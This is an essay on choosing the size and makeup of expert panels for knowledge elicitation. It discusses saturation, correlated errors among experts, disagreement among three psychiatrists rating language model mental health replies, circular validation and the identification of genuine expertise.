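A project also has to find more than one consideration. If there are ten, each used by 20 per cent of experts independently of the other nine, a panel of six will miss two or three on average and will find all ten only about one time in twenty.

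### Why new interviews stop producing anything new

Interviewers often stop when further interviews add nothing, a point that researchers call saturation. It can arrive long before the list is complete. Suppose that experts in some field use 30 considerations: ten that 80 per cent of them share, and 20 that only 10 per cent use. On average, six interviews would go like this:

| Interview | New considerations | Total so far |
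|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 16.9 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 18.2 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 19.4 |

By the sixth interview, each expert adds about one new consideration, so the interviewer might reasonably stop. But more than a third of the considerations are still missing, and nearly all of those are uncommon.

The same figures show how easily a project can overrate a small panel. The interviewer doesn't know that there are 30 considerations, so she has to compare the first three interviews with the total from all six. By that measure the first three experts supplied 79 per cent of the considerations, but the true figure is 51 per cent. Any study that treats the pooled answers of the experts it is testing as the complete list has this problem.

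Interviews with similar experts also reach saturation sooner than interviews with varied ones, because similar experts repeat each other. An interviewer who hears nothing new after the third interview may have covered the field, or may have interviewed three people who trained together.

### Where "four to six" comes from

The usual advice on this question is more confident than the research justifies. In *Development of a methodology for optimizing the elicited knowledge*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, Chao compared four ways of eliciting knowledge from 24 people: thinking aloud, interviews, deriving rules from examples, and repertory grids, in which people say how items resemble and differ from each other. The tasks were diagnosis, debugging and interpretation. Debugging was the only task in which the method significantly affected how much knowledge Chao obtained, and interviews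 and examples did best there. The experts' cognitive abilities also affected the share obtained, which suggests that the choice of experts can matter as well as the number. However, with 24 people spread over so many conditions, Chao could easily have missed real differences between the methods.

Chao and the dissertation's adviser, Gavriel Salvendy, later studied the number of experts directly in a 1994 paper and found that each added expert contributed less than the one before. In *How Many Experts?*, Crispen and Hoffman (2016) asked the same question about cognitive task analysis.

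The advice to use four to six experts seems to come partly from usability testing, where specialists look for faults in a design. If each evaluator independently notices 30 per cent of the faults, five evaluators will find 83 per cent of them. Four to six is also a convenient number for discussing a graph on a shared screen, but how easily a group can talk doesn't indicate how much knowledge is still missing.

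In *Tutor, Not Solver*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe PeteChat, a chatbot they built to help students on a university programming course without giving them the answers. They held four sessions with experts, who were two teaching assistants, a software developer and an interface designer. They defend the small number by arguing that a few evaluators typically find most of the usability problems, and that their aim was to improve the next version quickly.

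A small panel is enough to establish some findings. The designer pointed out that new users did not know what to ask and that the sidebar was closed by default. One person can notice a closed sidebar, and anybody can check it. The two teaching assistants also reported that heavy use of ChatGPT was pushing homework marks above 95 per cent while exam marks fell. They can raise that possibility, but somebody would have to examine the marks to see whether it was true.

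### Estimating how common a consideration is

A small panel is much more useful for discovering that a practice exists than for estimating how common it is. If one of three reviewers rewards reputation directly, the true share among all reviewers could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 91 per cent. If two of six do, the range is 4 to 78 per cent. Even if none of six do, the practice could be common, because a random panel of six would miss a practice shared by 39 per cent of reviewers about one time in twenty.

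Estimating what share of experts would report a consideration requires a larger study. Cognitive task analysis is traditionally done in depth with few people, as Militello, Salwei and colleagues note in *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*. They adapted it for 102 anaesthesiologists, who each worked through four simulated emergencies. If 20 per cent of a random sample that size reported a consideration, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way.

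Another solution is to count something other than experts. The PeteChat team had logs of 31 conversations from before they added any safeguards. Of the students' messages, 7 per cent asked for a direct answer and 13.4 per cent tested what the system would do. This is a small sample, but it is better evidence of how often students do these things than the impressions of two assistants.

Collecting more answers from each expert on a small panel provides more information about those experts but little about others. In *SpheriCity*, Qayyum, Werner and colleagues (2026) asked six sustainability experts to judge a chatbot that answers questions about how cities manage waste. Each expert used 15 statements to rate answers to 13 questions from three versions of the system, for a total of 3,510 ratings across the panel. Because the ratings came from only six people, Qayyum and colleagues treat their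 numerical results as directional patterns. They write that their goal was "not statistical generalization" but to bring out how experts reason and what worries them.

### When experts make the same mistakes

Even a large panel may contain less independent evidence than it seems to. Suppose that each of n experts estimates the chance that a project will succeed. Their errors have the same variance, σ², and any two experts' errors correlate at ρ. The variance of the error in their average is then:

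σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

With m independent experts it would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 4 ÷ 2.5, or 1.6.

| Experts on the panel | Worth if ρ = 0.2 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 11 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

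If the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent experts. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 11 experts to 100 raises the equivalent number only from 1.83 to 1.98.

The correlation here is between the experts' errors. Two experts may agree because both are right, so agreement alone doesn't show that their errors are correlated. Measuring the correlation requires knowing the right answers, and a project that already knew them would have less need of a panel. The formula also covers only errors that vary from case to case. If every reviewer overrates famous laboratories by the same amount, the average overrates them by that amount too.

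Experts in a field are likely to share errors because they read the same textbooks and learn from each other. They also use the same mental shortcuts as other people, and *Eliciting expert knowledge for anticipation* points out that these can bias the predictions of experts and laypeople alike. Bolger describes a review of 25 studies of auditors and accountants that found many of the standard biases, including overconfidence, anchoring, and neglecting how common something is. The reviewers concluded that experience and familiar tasks reduced many of these biases. A project can use this finding by giving experts cases that resemble their ordinary work.

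### Three psychiatrists

Experts can also disagree in ways that averaging won't remove. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 language model replies to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and other mental health problems. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going over the scales and practising together, then separately scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and how clearly the reply stated the limits of an AI system.

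The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. Values below 0.40 are poor by a common rule of thumb, and the values for the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Disagreement was greater for replies about suicide than for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

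The lowest figure was for stating limits. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for this quality, while psychiatrist A used 3, 4 and 5. Of the 170 replies that A scored as 4, C scored 163 as 2, and an average of 3 for those replies would describe neither psychiatrist's view. In interviews afterwards, C explained that a high score required the system to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A required only that the reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

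Jafari and colleagues trace the disagreements to three clinical frameworks. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and Expert C about whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. They argue that more training or a discussion to settle the scores wouldn't help, because an expert would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. They recommend asking experts to state their framework before they start, keeping each framework's scores separate, and sending cases where experts disagree to a human for review.

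The interviews were valuable because the scores alone could not have revealed C's rule. Hiring more psychiatrists would have hidden it further. If others resembled these three, the average score from 32 of them would meet the usual standard for reliability (0.75 or above) even for stating limits, but it would combine scores based on incompatible rules.

The case against settling the scores is less convincing. "States its limits" contains at least two variables: whether the reply includes a statement that it comes from an AI, and whether it includes a referral to a professional. A and C could probably agree on both by reading the reply. They would still disagree about how much each should count, but that dispute is narrower, and a clinic or company could decide it openly.

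With one psychiatrist per framework, the study also can't separate the effect of the framework from that of the person. C's strictness may come from attention to culture or from C's own rating habits. The psychiatrists described their frameworks after rating, so they may have been rationalising, and nobody rated the same reply twice, so their consistency is unknown. The paper also describes the scales for potential harm in opposite ways, first with 5 as the best score and later with high scores meaning more harm. C gave the highest harm scores, so the claim that C was strict throughout depends on which description is right. Jafari and colleagues rightly call the study an existence proof, since three psychiatrists are enough to show that trained experts can disagree in this way, but not how often they do.

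### How a panel misleads

If C had been the only psychiatrist, the project would have ended up with a standard that nearly every reply failed, and the builders might have taken it for the view of the profession. The best way to avoid mistaking one person's habit for the field's is to ask the other experts about the rule without saying whose it is. The variable dictionary should then record how many people the interviewer asked as well as how many agreed. A reader given only a list of considerations can't tell a rule held by the only expert asked from one held by one expert out of six.

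Panels recruited for convenience tend to consist of people who know each other. Qayyum and colleagues recruited their six experts through their own professional network, and all three psychiatrists had trained in the United States, but the researchers did choose psychiatrists who differed in specialism, theoretical approach and the patients they treated. An interviewer can easily get some variety by asking each expert to name a competent colleague who would disagree with her. It also helps to choose experts who can supply what the model still lacks. Mascaro and colleagues had more experts than usual to choose from during the lockdowns of 2020, and repeatedly had to decide which expertise they needed most.

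A dominant speaker can reduce the number of independent opinions on a panel during a single meeting. If five reviewers adopt the opinion of the sixth, their errors correlate perfectly and the panel provides only one independent opinion. Calibration sessions carry a milder version of this risk. Jafari and colleagues limited theirs partly because they feared that, after longer discussion, they would be measuring conformity instead of professional judgement. Any claim about how many experts independently hold a view should therefore rest on what they said privately before the meeting. What the group says later can go into the model, but it should not count as six independent opinions.

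When builders serve as experts, they judge their own work. The developer in the PeteChat sessions belonged to the team that had made the system. Li and colleagues recognised the problem and described that session as a stakeholder's reflection, not an independent evaluation. Even so, the paper's summary of the findings lists two technical features as strengths to preserve, and both are ones the developer had named as strengths. Builders are worth including because they know things that nobody else does, such as why a variable is missing. But it is better to label their contributions and leave them out of the evidence that the model works.

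Circular validation, in which the same people make a model and approve it, is harder to avoid when experts are scarce. Experts who forget a consideration while building a graph are likely to forget it again while checking it. The same problem can arise when experts help set the criteria. In the SpheriCity project, three experts took part in a workshop that produced the five qualities and 15 statements for judging the chatbot. This made the criteria relevant to the work, but a fault that nobody at the workshop thought of could lower a score only if it happened to fall under one of the statements. The experts' written comments partly made up for this. Two experts noticed that the system treated Florida as a city, which none of the statements specifically covered.

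A funder with six experts could build the graph with four of them and keep the other two to review it. If 20 per cent of reviewers use a consideration, four experts would miss it 41 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for all six. The funder can recover this loss by interviewing the other two in full before showing them the graph, much as newcomers reviewed the COVID-19 models. Their approval is still modest evidence, because if 20 per cent of the field would reject an arrow, two randomly chosen reviewers will both accept it 64 per cent of the time.

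### Who counts as an expert

Hoffman (2023) argues in *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems* that researchers need a way to tell who is an expert before they can ask how many experts a project needs. Researchers often accept ten years in a job as evidence of expertise. Hoffman objects that the figure is an average from studies of people such as famous musicians, that some people become highly proficient sooner, and that others reach a competent level and stay there. Time in a job also differs from time spent on the task. A professor may have served on grant panels for 20 years but read only a few proposals a year.

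Hoffman recommends combining at least two, and ideally three, of five kinds of evidence:

- a detailed career history, including hours spent on the task itself
- professional qualifications and achievements
- measured performance on familiar tasks
- whom colleagues go to for help with particular problems
- what interviews and similar methods reveal about the person's knowledge

Weather forecasting offices routinely calculate how much a forecaster's predictions improve on a forecast based only on the usual climate. Grant reviewers have no comparable measure, and funders usually choose them by publications and reputation. Bolger warns that such social marks of expertise may have little to do with ability.

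In some jobs nobody can become much better than a novice, however long they practise. In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau observed that weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters tend to perform well, while clinical psychologists, psychiatrists and court judges tend to perform poorly. He attributed much of the difference to their tasks. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who helped develop the critical decision method, began with opposite views of expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can develop it only if their environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and they have had long practice with good feedback. They added that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

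Bolger gives examples of what happens when these conditions fail. Life insurers often don't learn for many years whether they priced a policy correctly. Psychiatry lacks an objective standard for telling whether a practitioner is improving. A review of more than 50 comparisons between clinical psychologists and novices found that training made judgements more accurate but experience added virtually nothing, so graduate students did as well as people who had practised for years. Professional habits can make experts worse than novices, as when doctors overdiagnose to protect themselves from lawsuits.

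One psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study said that psychiatrists are only 54 per cent accurate at predicting suicide risk, and another remarked that "there's no blood test for a good response." The psychiatrists were also rating single replies to fictional people, so there were no outcomes to compare with their ratings.

Grant reviewers also get little feedback on their judgements. Funders rarely tell them how the projects they supported turned out, and the projects they turned down may never take place. If Reviewer 1 is wrong to distrust unknown teams, her low scores make it less likely that those teams will get funding and show that she was wrong.

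The causal graph lets the funder consider feedback one variable at a time. Reviewer 1 may be a good judge of whether a sensor can be built in two years, because she has built sensors and seen her own schedules slip. She has had far less chance to learn which new ideas will matter in 20 years. With separate judgements instead of a single score, the funder could rely on her for feasibility and look for other evidence about novelty.

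A causal model can accurately describe how a reviewer judges proposals even if the reviewer judges them badly. If Reviewer 1's distrust of unknown teams is unjustified, adding reviewers who share it will only make the graph look better supported. To find out whether the distrust is justified, the funder would have to fund some proposals from unknown teams that the panel had marked down, and see how they did.

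### What small panels are good for

One expert is enough to refute some claims. If the funder's guidance states that reputation never affects scores directly, a single reviewer whose scores change with the CVs proves it wrong. The evidence has to be good, but it can come from having that reviewer score many proposals, which is easier than finding more reviewers.

A panel may also be the whole population. Suppose the funder employs only three reviewers and wants to know how they score its proposals. If one of them rewards reputation directly, the share is exactly one in three. The 1 to 91 per cent range matters only for conclusions about reviewers elsewhere or whoever replaces these three.

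Interviewing one expert at length can also reveal things that a larger study would miss, because a questionnaire sent to 100 reviewers can ask only about considerations its author already knows. Someone would have to mention the departed engineer in an interview before a survey could count how many reviewers cared. It therefore makes sense to interview a few varied experts at length first, then send a short survey to many more if the numbers matter.

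Some knowledge is held by too few people to recruit a larger panel. Hoffman describes a project at American electricity companies where many senior staff were about to retire. There was no time to test anyone's performance, so managers picked the people everybody went to for a particular problem, including some who were the only expert on something important. If only one person knew how to take apart and rebuild a turbine, interviewers had to record his knowledge before he left.
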